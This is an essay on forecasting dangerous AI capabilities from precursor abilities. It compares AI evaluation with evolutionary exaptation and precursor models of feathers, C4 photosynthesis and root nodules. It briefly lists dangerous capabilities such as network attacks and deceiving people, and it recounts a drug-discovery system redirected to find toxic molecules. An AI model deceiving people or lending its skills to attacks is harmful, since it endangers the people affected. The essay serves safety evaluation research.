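# Can dangerous AI capabilities be forecast from precursor abilities that arose for other purposes?

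## What exaptation is, and what counts as a precursor of a dangerous capability

Exaptation is a term from evolutionary biology for a trait that arose for one function, or for none, and later came to serve another. The standard example is feathers, which dinosaurs had before any animal used them to fly. The skills of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can also be put to new uses. Companies train these systems to write software, solve mathematical problems and answer scientific questions, and the same skills can help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. If harmful uses develop from harmless skills in some regular way, measuring the harmless skills might give researchers warning. Biologists face a similar question when they ask how much anyone can predict about how a lineage's descendants will use the traits it has now.

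### Adaptation, exaptation and preadaptation

Biologists long used the word "adaptation" in two senses. Some reserved it for features that natural selection built for their current function, while others applied it to any feature that now helps an organism survive and reproduce, whatever its history. In *Exaptation*, the palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) kept "adaptation" for the first sense and coined "exaptation" for useful features that "evolved for other usages (or for no function at all)" and took on their present role later.

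In Gould and Vrba's account, feathers first evolved as insulation. Larger feathers on the forelimbs then helped a running animal catch insects. The enlarged surface later made flight possible, and selection then reshaped feathers, skeleton and nervous control for flying. An adaptation for one use thus became an exaptation for the next, and Gould and Vrba called the changes that followed secondary adaptations. A modern wing combines exaptations and secondary adaptations. They did not insist on the details, but they said that finding a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle the main point.

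Paleontologists have since found fossils of that general kind, mainly in Early Cretaceous rocks in China. Xu and Barrett (2025) review them in *The origin and early evolution of feathers* and conclude that feathers came before both birds and flight. Many of these animals lived later than *Archaeopteryx*, the earliest known bird, so they are relatives of its ancestors, and the conclusion depends on their place in the family tree. The first feathers were simple filaments, most likely used for insulation, camouflage or display, and possibly for several of these at once.

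Before 1982, biologists called a feature a preadaptation if it happened to suit a use it did not yet have. Gould and Vrba wanted to drop the term because it suggests that evolution prepared the feature in advance, when a dinosaur's feathers, for example, were selected for warmth regardless of any later use in flight. They proposed "preaptation" for an exaptation that is still potential. But they could identify a dinosaur's feathers as potential equipment for flight only "with the hindsight of history", which a forecaster does not have.

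A forecaster needs a more modest concept, the precursor trait, which is an ancestral feature that makes a later trait more likely to evolve. Calling feathers an exaptation for flight describes one history, whereas calling them a precursor means that having feathers made flight more likely to evolve. Testing that claim requires comparing many lineages, some with feathers and some without.

By that standard, simple feathers are a weak sign of flight. *Yutyrannus*, a relative of *Tyrannosaurus*, had filaments, and nothing in its line ever flew. The delay between simple feathers and flight is also long and uncertain. One reading of the fossils that Xu and Barrett discuss dates feathers to about 245 million years ago, more than 90 million years before *Archaeopteryx*. Another dates them to the Early Jurassic, which shortens the gap to a few tens of millions of years. Feathers with a central shaft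 and flat vanes are much more closely linked to flight, but flight may have begun at about the same point in the family tree as they did. An observer watching for flight would have had to choose between an early sign with many false alarms (cases where the sign appears and the event never follows) and a late sign with almost no lead time (the interval between the warning and the event).

Some biologists think the term "exaptation" was a mistake. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the website Why Evolution Is True, argues that penguin wings are existing structures that selection modified for swimming, and that such a change of function needs no special term. By contrast, *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* treats exaptation as an established part of textbook biology. The disagreement matters little for forecasting,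 because both sides accept that structures change function. The open question is whether anyone can predict which structures will take on which new functions.

### Spandrels and latent traits

A trait can also become useful without having had any earlier function. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, borrowed the term "spandrel" from architecture, where it refers to the tapering triangular spaces left between rounded arches when a dome is mounted on them. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might suppose the architect designed the building around the mosaics. In biology, a spandrel is a by-product of other traits, and it may or may not become useful later. Gould and Lewontin complained that their colleagues kept inferring why a trait arose from what it does now. Forecasters can make the opposite mistake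 of assuming that a trait will only ever do what it arose to do.

A latent trait is an ability that is already present but does not show until the environment changes. Karve and Wagner (2022), in *Environmental complexity is more important than mutation*, found many such traits in the bacterium *E. coli*. Populations that evolved to withstand one antibiotic could also grow among other toxic substances they had never been exposed to. *Hidden paths to endless forms most wonderful* describes how a latent trait can arise from a genetic change with two effects, one immediately useful and the other invisible until the organism enters a different environment.

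Feathers are an example here too. The black heron of Africa spreads its wings over shallow water to make shade in which it can see fish. Gould and Vrba report that its wings do not seem to differ from those of closely related herons that never hunt this way. The relatives' wings would presumably cast the same shade, but those birds lack the behaviour, and a study of how well they fly would never reveal that their wings could be used for hunting like this.

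### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, they run an immense quantity of text through a network of adjustable connections, and an algorithm corrects the connections whenever the network predicts badly. Post-training then relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The score may reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer.

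People use finished language models for many things they weren't pretrained to do. Nolfi's *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reviews a wide range of abilities with no direct connection to predicting the next word. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) makes the comparison to biology explicit and adds that a system's original purpose can leave it with features that its new purpose alone doesn't explain.

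Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) uses the example of Play-Doh, which was originally a wallpaper cleaner. After children played with it, its makers began to sell it as a toy and added colours and moulds, so that being a toy became its intended purpose. Similarly, when a skill first appears as a by-product of pretraining and developers then start to reward it, it becomes a product of deliberate training, much as the flight feather is a product of selection for flight. A forecast that still treats the skill as a by-product, improving at the same pace as other abilities, may then be badly out of date.

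Developers and outside researchers track abilities with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets them compare models with each other and over time. GPQA, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified tests programming. A precursor ability, the AI counterpart of a precursor trait, is a measurable skill that observers treat as a sign that some other capability is near. Benchmark scores can misrepresent a precursor ability, even if that ability does predict the other capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance on tests and performance in real conditions, and one cause is that some models were trained on the test questions.

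### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm if a person misused it or if the system itself acted badly. Whether the system is inclined to do it must be tested separately. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) considers harm on the scale of, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including attacking computer systems, deceiving people, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems.

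The line between precursor abilities and dangerous capabilities is partly a matter of judgement. Shevlane and colleagues left reading comprehension and web browsing off their list because these abilities are useful for everything, even though they are relevant to nearly every item on it. They kept long-horizon planning, which is also useful for many harmless things. The choice of where to draw the line affects how much warning a given test appears to provide.

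Shevlane and colleagues write that developers can produce these capabilities "without actively seeking" them. Programming skill is the clearest example. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a system that helps people write and debug code can use the same ability to discover vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can exploit. Defenders also want to find those flaws to fix them, so a developer cannot train the skill away without harming security.

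### Three ways in which one ability can precede another

An ability A may appear in AI models before a hazard B. That order alone is weak evidence that A is a useful warning of B, because at least three different relations between A and B can produce it.

A may be a component that B requires. Shevlane and colleagues break attacks on computer systems into parts: finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading detection. A model that cannot write working code cannot carry out such an attack alone. The absence of A therefore rules out B for now, but its presence is much weaker evidence of B because the model may still lack the other parts.

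The absence of a component does not always rule out a dangerous capability. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply the skill that a model lacks. A test may also miss an ability that better instructions or tools would bring out. Researchers call the work of bringing out such abilities elicitation. Finally, a component may be necessary for only one way of achieving a capability. Birds need feathers to fly, but bats fly with wings of skin, so a lack of feathers does not rule out flight.

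Two abilities can also improve together because they share a cause, even if neither is part of the other. Anderljung and colleagues observe that the overall performance of AI models has tended to improve smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Such a general improvement can raise both an AI's chemistry scores and its skill at finding software flaws in the same model generation.

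A warning sign of this sort may give no lead time, because A need not appear before B. The order depends largely on the difficulty of the test used to measure A. Models will pass a test that is easier than B before they acquire B, but they may pass a harder one only afterward. A developer who trains a model on the test's subject will also cause a false alarm, by raising the score without raising general skill by the same amount. Holding back A would do nothing to hold back B.

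Reuse is exaptation in the strict sense, in which machinery that does one job later does a second. Anderljung and colleagues cite researchers who took a system for discovering drugs and set it to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be at least as deadly. The system could already search for molecules with chosen properties, so the researchers only had to change the goal.

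With reuse, the lead time depends on how long that further step takes, and measuring A more precisely will not reveal this. For feathers, the step took millions of years, and in most feathered lineages it never happened. For the drug-discovery system, it was a change of instructions. In other cases it might be a new tool, more training, or a user who thinks to ask. A forecaster who suspects reuse has to work out what is still missing between A and B, and who has a reason to supply it.

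Many real cases mix these relations. Programming is a component of most attacks on software and improves along with general skill, and an attacker can directly reuse knowledge of how programs fail. Researchers can partly separate the relations by training two models alike except that one gets no practice in A. If that model is worse at B, then B relies on A as a component or as reused machinery. If both models develop B equally well, a shared cause is the better explanation. Observing that A and B rise together across a set of finished models isn't enough to tell which relation holds.

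### Where the comparison with evolution holds and where it fails

The central similarity between evolution and AI training is that each selects for one thing and produces something that can also do another. Selection for insulation left animals with structures that could later serve as flight surfaces, and training on text prediction left models with abilities that nobody had specified.

In other respects AI differs from biology, often in ways that make forecasting easier. Gould and Vrba held that all exaptations "originate randomly with respect to their effects". On their view, feathers arose for reasons unrelated to flight. AI developers, however, choose their training tasks and know a good deal about related uses of the skills those tasks teach. A company that rewards a model for repairing software has good reason to expect the model to get better at finding flaws too. This alone should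 make some hazards easier to foresee in AI than their counterparts in biology.

Developers can also test AI models before a dangerous capability appears, whereas no one could test early feathered dinosaurs to predict whether their descendants would fly. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers examine weaker models for early signs before a large training run, try to forecast the run's results, and repeat the tests at regular intervals during it.

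AI offers few independent cases. Evolution has produced very many lineages, so a biologist can count how often one trait preceded another. Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so few exist. Most share the same basic design, the transformer, and learn from text gathered across the internet. Some developers also train one model on the outputs of another, a method called distillation, which passes abilities directly from one to the other. Twenty models in which ability A came before ability B may therefore amount to far fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence.

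The definition of exaptation also fits AI imperfectly, because a biological exaptation helps the organism that has it. A hazardous capability need not benefit the AI system, since a person can put it to use, and can do so in an afternoon. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of users who discovered that asking a model to reason step by step considerably improved its answers, though the model had not changed. An ability like that is close to a latent trait, and an estimate of how long it will take to appear would be too long if it were based on the pace of evolution, or even on the interval between one model and the next.

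### When a hazard arrives, and which hazards exist

Forecasting a dangerous capability can mean predicting when a model will be capable of a specific hazard, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It can also mean identifying which hazards exist, including those nobody has thought to name. Evidence for one kind of forecasting is often weak evidence for the other.

Researchers forecasting when a given dangerous capability will appear have a definite target. They can build a test for it, look for easier abilities that tend to come first, and project the scores forward. They can still be wrong, because steady progress overall does not guarantee steady progress on each skill. Anderljung and colleagues cite unscrambling words and modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) as skills that seemed to improve suddenly in models whose general performance was rising smoothly,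 though they acknowledge that the finding is disputed. But such errors eventually come to light, and forecasters can learn from them.

The question of which hazards exist offers no such target. Shevlane and colleagues describe their list of nine dangerous capabilities as incomplete. Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test for everything a general-purpose model might do well, because there are so many tasks. Nolfi asks whether the full set of abilities that such models could develop is predictable even in principle. Some theorists of biology go further and argue that nobody can list the possible new functions of an existing trait in advance. A naturalist who already had flight in mind could have watched for vaned feathers, but would have had no reason to watch for a canopy that helps a heron see fish.

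Better benchmarks and longer records help predict when a dangerous capability will appear, but finding hazards that no one has named yet depends more on open-ended exploration. Much of that exploration has happened only after release. Anderljung and colleagues found that giving models to limited groups of users had been a key way to learn what the models could do, and that users repeatedly got more out of them than the developers expected.

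## Can a new function be predicted in principle?

Some theorists hold that nobody can list a trait's new functions in advance. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) take this view in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, and conclude that we can neither derive what evolution will produce from laws nor assign probabilities to it. If they are right and the same holds for AI, looking for precursors of dangerous capabilities could be hopeless.

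### Why nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver

The argument starts from a contrast with physics. To predict how seven balls will roll across a billiard table, physicists must first define the phase space, the set of all positions and momenta the balls could have. The laws of motion then determine one path through it. The path may be too chaotic to calculate far ahead, but it always stays within the phase space.

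In biology, the possibilities that matter are functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a sound. Only the pumping helps keep the animal alive, so pumping is its function and the sound is a side effect. But a side effect can become useful when circumstances change, and biologists can learn that it has only afterwards, from the results of natural selection. To write down a phase space for evolution, a biologist would have to list every potentially useful effect of every part.

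Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, uses a screwdriver to explain why no such list exists. It can drive a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door open, stab someone or, tied to a stick, spear fish. Kauffman says that the number of uses is indefinite and that the uses, unlike the whole numbers, have no natural order. He infers that no algorithm (a step-by-step procedure a computer could follow) can list them all or search for a new one. A protein in a bacterium is a "molecular screwdriver" in the same sense, because any of its effects might one day help the cell.

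New functions also change what can evolve next. Longo and colleagues give the example of the swim bladder, an organ that lets a fish hover without sinking or rising. Water got into the lungs of some early fish, leaving a sac of air and water that evolved into the swim bladder. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. The researchers call this "enablement" because the swim bladder makes the worm's way of life possible without causing it.

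Longo and colleagues conclude that without a phase space nobody can write equations for evolution. They argue that nobody can calculate probabilities for future evolution either, because "we do not even know what 'can' happen". A gambler can calculate the odds for a die because it has six faces and its symmetry makes them equally likely, but evolution has no complete set of outcomes to divide the probability among.

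### Where the argument is weak

The claim about algorithms is too strong, because things without a natural order can still be listed. A computer could print every possible English text, starting with the shortest, and any use that a person can describe in English would eventually appear. Longo and colleagues say that new functions may require new words, but people can usually explain a new word with old ones. The list would still be useless to a forecaster, because nearly all of it would be nonsense and the computer would have no general way to pick out the uses that work. So in practice, nobody can go through all the future uses of a trait and check each one.

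The claim about probability is weaker. Whether a certain group of animals will evolve flight in the next ten million years has only two possible outcomes, yes or no, and these cover everything that could happen, including developments nobody has imagined. Similarly, an insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down this year without listing every way a fire can start. The insurer counts how many similar houses have burned down, which doesn't rely on symmetry.

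Biologists can sometimes count in this way too. Longo and colleagues point out that octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar camera-like eyes independently. They deny that this repetition measures chance, because the space of possibilities was never fixed. But biologists can count how often a named trait has arisen without such a space. Forecasting from that count assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and here their argument is strong, because every new function alters the conditions for the next. That makes a forecast for millions of years ahead much more doubtful than one for the near future. Longo and colleagues allow that scientists may propose phase spaces "locally", and Kauffman says only that new uses are "typically" impossible to state in advance.

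A forecaster can estimate how often surprises occur without knowing what they will be. If users of each of the last ten AI models found about three harmful uses that the developer had not listed, it would be reasonable to expect users of the next model to find a few as well.

### The argument applied to AI

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) use the same reasoning to argue that AI systems built on algorithms cannot reach general intelligence. Their main example is an engine block, which has many uses that nobody can deduce from one another. Besides powering a car, it can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corners can crack coconuts.

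They argue that an algorithm works with a fixed stock of categories, which it can combine in enormous numbers of ways but cannot add to. They think statistical learning does not help, because a program that keeps updating its estimates of how well engine blocks hold down paper will never discover that they also crack coconuts.

They expect the objection that deep learning, the method behind language models, finds patterns that nobody specified. They reply that designers still choose the data and the score that training improves, and that a surprising move by a chess program is a deduction too long for people to follow. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, likewise argues that living things, unlike algorithms, can set their own goals.

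One of Roli and colleagues' examples now looks weak. They argue that mathematical discovery goes beyond algorithms because it depends on insight, but AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Defenders of the argument could answer that a proof is still a deduction from existing premises. But if deduction can achieve that much, the supposed limit doesn't help much in predicting which tasks AI will be unable to do.

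It also matters little for safety whether an AI system is a true agent or a good imitation, because a hospital whose network has stopped working suffers the same harm either way. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that their argument might have no practical importance if no observation could distinguish the two. They answer that their account of agency explains more about living things. That may be true, but the account doesn't give forecasters anything to measure.

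Their argument is more convincing when applied to the people who test AI, because a set of safety tests is itself a fixed stock of categories. Rising scores on a hacking test improve an estimate of hacking ability, but they will never show a hazard that nobody has written a test for. The AI system also doesn't have to discover the new use. People can supply the new goal, as researchers did when they turned a drug-discovery system towards poisons.

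Roli and colleagues compare this limit with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows, roughly, that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Mathematicians still use number theory for most problems. Similarly, scientists can extend a model whenever they meet a behaviour it leaves out, though they will never finish. A developer can add a test for each hazard someone discovers, but the tests will still be incomplete.

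### Forecasting a use that someone has named

The engine block example also shows that a use is much easier to predict once someone has named it. Roli and colleagues concede that a program could work out that the block can break coconuts from three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners, such corners break breakable things, and coconuts are breakable. The hard part was thinking of coconuts, and once someone has done that, anyone can gather the relevant facts, make a prediction and test it.

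The philosopher Pence observes that biologists keep producing mathematical models that predict evolution, despite its reputation for being unpredictable. For example, researchers have modelled how well different strains of H3N2, a seasonal flu virus, escape people's immunity and how much their mutations damage the virus. These models are better than a comparison model without natural selection at predicting which groups of related strains will spread, but only for about a year ahead.

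How predictable evolution is depends heavily on the level of detail. When researchers let several identical populations of microbes evolve separately, most of the individual DNA changes turn up in only one population. Yet the changes often affect the same genes, and the populations often improve at similar rates. In *When and Why is Evolution Predictable Or Not*, Burford Reiskind gives the example that ecologists may be unable to predict which tree will form a forest's canopy but still be confident that some tree will.

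Biologists can make detailed predictions when they understand the mechanism well. eLife's *How to predict where evolution will go next* describes a study by Lind and colleagues of a trait that can arise through several known molecular pathways. They modelled how often evolution would use each of the three most common pathways and which genes would mutate. Their models predicted the genes accurately, but only after the team accounted for natural selection and for places in the DNA where mutations are unusually frequent. The success therefore depended partly on knowledge that a forecaster might not have at the start.

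These forecasts work when populations are large and reproduce mostly without sex, mutations are plentiful, and selection is strong. Plentiful mutations shorten the wait for a useful one to appear by chance, and strong selection makes its spread depend less on luck. Researchers also need to know which traits selection is acting on and how those traits affect one another. Even if evolution would take the same course every time, a forecaster would still need a model that captures that course.

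AI training meets some of these conditions. Developers choose the score that training improves, they apply strong pressure to raise it, and the next model is usually months away. But they change their methods between models, which can make past results a poor guide.

These biological forecasts all concern outcomes that researchers had named beforehand, such as a virus escaping immunity. They show that evolution is far from completely unpredictable. But none of them identified a function nobody had thought of, so they do not refute Longo and colleagues on that point.

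### If every trait has a precursor

A different objection is that precursors are too easy to find. Evolution modifies what already exists, so anyone who looks back from a new trait will find an older one it came from. Mammals hear with bones that evolved from their ancestors' jawbones, and some bacteria swim with flagella built from proteins that once had other functions. On this view, saying that a dangerous capability had a precursor is true but uninformative.

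Some definitions in biology are open to the objection. In *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022) define preadaptation as the "potential for a trait to acquire a new adaptive function" if selection changes. Almost any trait has that potential under some change in selection.

Rayner and colleagues describe populations of threespine stickleback, a small fish, that colonised freshwater lakes and faced less danger from predators there for up to 20,000 years, but kept some of their old defensive behaviour. When trout later arrived, the fish quickly developed stronger defences, and the researchers suggest that the leftover behaviour may have helped. To test this, a biologist would need to compare these fish with others that had lost the behaviour before the trout came. If both groups developed defences equally often and equally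 fast, the old behaviour made no difference.

To count as a precursor, the old trait has to make the later one more likely. Let A be the suspected precursor and B the later trait. A number called the likelihood ratio measures how strongly A points to B:

**Likelihood ratio = P(A | B follows) / P(A | B does not follow)**

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The top of the fraction is the share with A among lineages that later evolved B, and the bottom is the share with A among lineages that did not.

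Imagine 200 lineages, of which 20 evolve B within a set period.

| | B follows | B does not follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| A absent | 5 | 135 | 140 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Of the 20 lineages that evolve B, 15 (75%) had A. Of the 180 that do not, 45 (25%) had A. The likelihood ratio is therefore 75/25 = 3.

A forecaster who finds A multiplies the prior odds of B by this number. Here 20 lineages evolve B and 180 do not, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Finding A raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. This matches the table, where 15 of the 60 lineages with A evolve B. Of the 140 lineages without A, only 5 evolve B, or just under 4%.

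So A helps predict B, but three out of four lineages that have A never evolve B. When B is rare overall, even a good precursor produces mostly false alarms.

The ratio also answers the objection that the idea of a precursor is empty. All 200 lineages consist of cells, and B could not have evolved without them. But since every lineage has cells whether or not B follows, their likelihood ratio is 1, and finding them does not change the odds of B. Similarly, nearly every current language model has reading comprehension, so it cannot help a forecaster tell which model will become dangerous.

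The result depends on careful counting. Researchers have to choose A and record who has it before they know where B appeared. If they search through old traits afterwards, some will match B by luck. They also need a deadline, because a lineage that lacks B today may evolve it later. The deadline is especially important in AI, because general progress may eventually bring a capability to every developer's models, which would leave no cases for the bottom of the fraction. Asking whether B follows within a year avoids this.

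A high ratio doesn't show that A causes B, since both may result from a general improvement. A forecaster can still use A as a warning of B, as long as the two keep occurring together.

### Hazards nobody has named

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires first specifying B. Researchers can specify B for a known hazard, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and the argument that possible uses can't all be listed doesn't rule out a good forecast in that case.

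Forecasters cannot put a hazard into the formula as B if nobody has thought of it. They can still estimate how often surprises occur and watch for broad kinds of harm, much as an ecologist can expect a forest canopy without knowing which tree species will form it. But they cannot choose a precursor for a specific hazard, or test whether the precursor predicts it, until someone has imagined or encountered that hazard.

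## Evidence from comparing species: grasses, weeds and pathogens

To tell whether one trait made a later one more likely, biologists need to know which ancestors had the earlier trait. Few ancestors left fossils that show this, so biologists infer their traits from living species and the family tree that connects them. These comparisons provide good evidence that precursors exist. They also show that some lineages apparently carried a precursor for tens of millions of years and never gained the later trait.

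### Finding a hidden precursor on a family tree

A family tree built from DNA shows how species are related and roughly when their ancestors separated. Biologists mark on the tree which living species have a trait and ask what history would produce that pattern. If the trait arose many times in one group and never elsewhere, something about that group probably made the trait easier to evolve.

The simplest model has two states, absent and present, with fixed rates for gaining and losing the trait. It describes a clustered trait badly, because it treats every lineage without the trait as equally likely to gain it. Marazzi, Ané and colleagues (2012), in *Locating evolutionary precursors on a phylogenetic tree*, developed a model that divides "absent" into two states. A lineage can gain the trait only after it has entered a precursor state:

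**no precursor → precursor → visible trait**

Lineages can also move backwards along this path. Nobody observes the precursor directly, because living species in the first two states both lack the trait. A computer tries many sets of rates for the steps. For each set, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the living species, and it keeps the set that makes the observed pattern most probable. It can then estimate how likely each ancestor was to be in the precursor state.

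A model with more adjustable rates usually fits the data better, even if the extra rates don't correspond to anything real. Researchers therefore compare models by a score such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra rate, so lower scores are better.

The method is seriously limited for forecasting because it locates the precursor by looking at where the trait later appeared. In the model, "precursor" is only a name for whatever made the difference, which might be a gene, a body part or a change in the surroundings. A forecaster would still have to identify the precursor and find a way to measure it.

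### Leaf anatomy before C4 photosynthesis

Most plants make sugar by C3 photosynthesis, which becomes less efficient when carbon dioxide is scarce. Some plants have evolved a modified process, C4, that concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf. In most C4 plants, one set of cells captures it and passes it to a sheath of cells around the veins, where the plant turns it into sugar. C4 plants do especially well in warm, sunny and dry places.

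Flowering plants have evolved C4 photosynthesis more than 62 times, including 22 to 24 times in grasses (Christin, Osborne and colleagues, 2013, *Anatomical enablers and the evolution of C4 photosynthesis in grasses*). Most grasses belong to one of two groups, BEP (which includes wheat and rice) and PACMAD (which includes maize). The groups have roughly 5,400 and 5,700 species, yet every C4 origin in grasses occurred in PACMAD. If each of 22 origins had been equally likely to occur in either group, the chance of all of them occurring in the same one would be about one in two million.

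Chemistry does not explain the difference. Grasses in both groups have the basic metabolic equipment for C4, according to Brown University's (2012) account of the research, and Christin and colleagues write that C3 plants already have all the enzymes C4 needs. Finding these enzymes in a grass would therefore not have helped anyone predict whether it would evolve C4, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

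The researchers instead measured leaf structure in thin slices from 157 species: 52 C4 grasses, 62 PACMAD grasses that still use C3, 37 BEP grasses and 6 more distant relatives. Before using any of these measurements, they fitted the hidden-precursor model to the family tree. It scored 4.7 AIC points better than the two-state model, or roughly ten times as much support. In the fitted model, the precursor arose once, on the branch leading to PACMAD, and lineages moved from the precursor to C4 about five times as fast as they gained the precursor, although a version with equal rates fitted almost as well.

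Christin and colleagues then searched for a physical feature that could be the precursor. The best candidate was the share of leaf tissue in the outer sheath around the veins:

**Sheath share = outer sheath area / (outer sheath area + mesophyll area)**

Mesophyll, the tissue between the veins and the leaf's surface, is where C3 photosynthesis takes place. The leaves of C4 grasses kept changing after C4 evolved, so living C4 species could not show what leaves were like beforehand. The team therefore fitted this part of the analysis to C3 species only and looked at which of them were among the closest relatives of a C4 lineage. Grasses were much more likely to evolve C4 once the sheath share exceeded 15%.

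In the reconstructed history, the common ancestor of BEP and PACMAD grasses had large sheath cells and closely spaced veins, so its leaves may already have suited C4. But carbon dioxide was plentiful then, so C4 would have brought little advantage. Sheath cells later shrank in most BEP grasses. When carbon dioxide levels fell, around 30 million years ago, only PACMAD grasses still had the right combination. Someone studying the common ancestor's leaves could have predicted their use in C4 only by foreseeing a change in the atmosphere tens of millions of years ahead.

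Many lineages with the precursor never evolved C4. All 62 sampled PACMAD species that use C3 descend from an ancestor that, according to the model, had the precursor, while 17 sampled lineages from that ancestor became C4. A few BEP grasses also passed the 15% threshold and stayed C3. These numbers don't give a false-alarm rate, because many of the 62 species are close relatives and can't be counted as separate failures, and some may have lost the precursor. The team also deliberately chose C3 species closely related to C4 ones.

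The evidence that leaf anatomy was the cause is weaker than it looks from the odds of one in two million. If the precursor arose only once, any other feature that appeared on the same branch and persisted in PACMAD would match the pattern equally well. The leaf measurements help because sheath size also varies within each group. AI would have a similar problem if every model that became good at hacking came from one family, since anything peculiar to that family would look like a precursor.

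Independent groups of plants offer a better check. *Evolutionary Convergence of C4 Photosynthesis* examines the four o'clock family, which is not closely related to grasses. In this family, C3 species closely related to C4 plants have sheath cells about as large as those of the C4 plants and containing many chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis. This supports the idea that sheath anatomy matters, but these C3 plants are also further examples of the anatomy without C4.

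A precursor may also apply to only one route. Half of the C4 grasses in Christin and colleagues' sample use the outer sheath, to which the 15% threshold applies, and the other half use an inner sheath. The sheath's share of the tissue had to grow 1.8-fold on average for the outer route and fourfold for the inner route. Some lineages achieved the larger increase by growing additional small veins. Lundgren, Dunning and colleagues (2018) report in *C4 anatomy can evolve via a single developmental change* that the anatomical step was short in at least one grass. An observer who watched only the outer sheath would have missed some of the grasses that were about to evolve C4.

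### The ancient event behind nitrogen-fixing plants

Peas, alders and some other plants house bacteria in small root swellings called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. All these plants belong to the nitrogen-fixing clade, a single group of about 30,000 species that also includes many plants without nodules, such as oaks and apples. *Harnessing omics to decode the mechanisms of symbiotic nitrogen fixation* (2025) counts 28 families in the clade, only 10 of which include species that form nodules.

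The Max Planck Society's *Blossoming partnership with a root* summarizes a 2014 study of how this partnership evolved. The researchers, who included the biologist Jens Kattge, combined records for 3,467 species with a family tree of flowering plants. Most of the models they compared allowed a precursor but did not require one. In the best-fitting model, a precursor arose only once, slightly more than 100 million years ago. The second-best model placed the precursor's origin at the same point.

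The team expressed its rates in events per 100 million lineage-years, where one lineage-year is one lineage existing for one year:

| Change | Events per 100 million lineage-years |
|---|---|
| Gaining the precursor | 0.01 |
| Going from the precursor to nodules | 0.91 |
| Losing the precursor | 1.25 |

In a given period, a lineage with the precursor was therefore about 90 times as likely to develop nodules as a lineage without it was to gain the precursor. By most standards that makes the precursor a very strong warning sign, but a lineage with it still had less than a 1% chance of developing nodules in the next million years and was more likely to lose the precursor. By the model's estimate, nodules evolved about 8 times and lineages lost the precursor about 17 times. The 17 losses are only a rough count of the lineages in which the precursor never led to nodules, because some of them may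 have had nodules earlier. Other plants, such as hornbeams, probably still have the precursor but don't use it.

In a larger, later study, *Shifts in evolutionary lability underlie independent gains and losses of root-nodule symbiosis*, Kates, O'Meara and colleagues (2024) used preserved museum specimens to build a tree of 12,768 species in the clade and found 16 gains and 10 losses of nodules. In their best model, a lineage with the precursor could gain nodules only by first passing through an intermediate state. They describe the ancient change as "necessary but not sufficient".

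The intermediate state predicted nodules much better than the precursor did. Lineages moved from it to nodules ten times as fast as they had entered it from the precursor, but they were just as likely to leave it without gaining nodules. The state was also so brief that the researchers could not assign it to any particular ancestor. As with feathers and flight, the precursor was often not followed by the later trait, and the intermediate state gave little warning.

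Some biologists read the same history differently. *Phylogenomics reveals multiple losses of nitrogen-fixing root nodule symbiosis* (2018) compares the genomes of 37 plant species. *NIN*, a gene that nodules require, was damaged or missing in 10 of the 13 plants from the clade that have no nodules. One explanation is that the clade's common ancestor already had nodules and many of its descendants lost them. In that case, the plants without nodules had ancestors with the trait, so they are not false alarms, and there may have been no long period in which the precursor existed without the trait.

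Kates and colleagues reply that plants could have acquired the necessary genes before they had nodules, and that lineages that never formed nodules could then have lost those genes. They also tested the rival history by forcing the common ancestor to have nodules. The model then fitted much worse, and in the best reconstruction the ancestor's descendants lost nodules quickly and regained them many times. Even when they made losing nodules more than 60 times as easy as gaining them, an ancestor without nodules was still more likely under the model.

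Cathebras, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A novel cis-element enabled bacterial uptake by plant cells*, identified a candidate for the ancient change, a stretch of DNA that helps control *NIN* and occurs only in the nitrogen-fixing clade. In a legume with a broken *NIN* gene, a replacement copy had to include this stretch to restore the channels through which bacteria enter the root. Plants that have lost the stretch have tended to lose the partnership too. The discovery makes a single ancient event more believable, but it fits either history, because the ancestor could have gained the DNA along with nodules or long before them.

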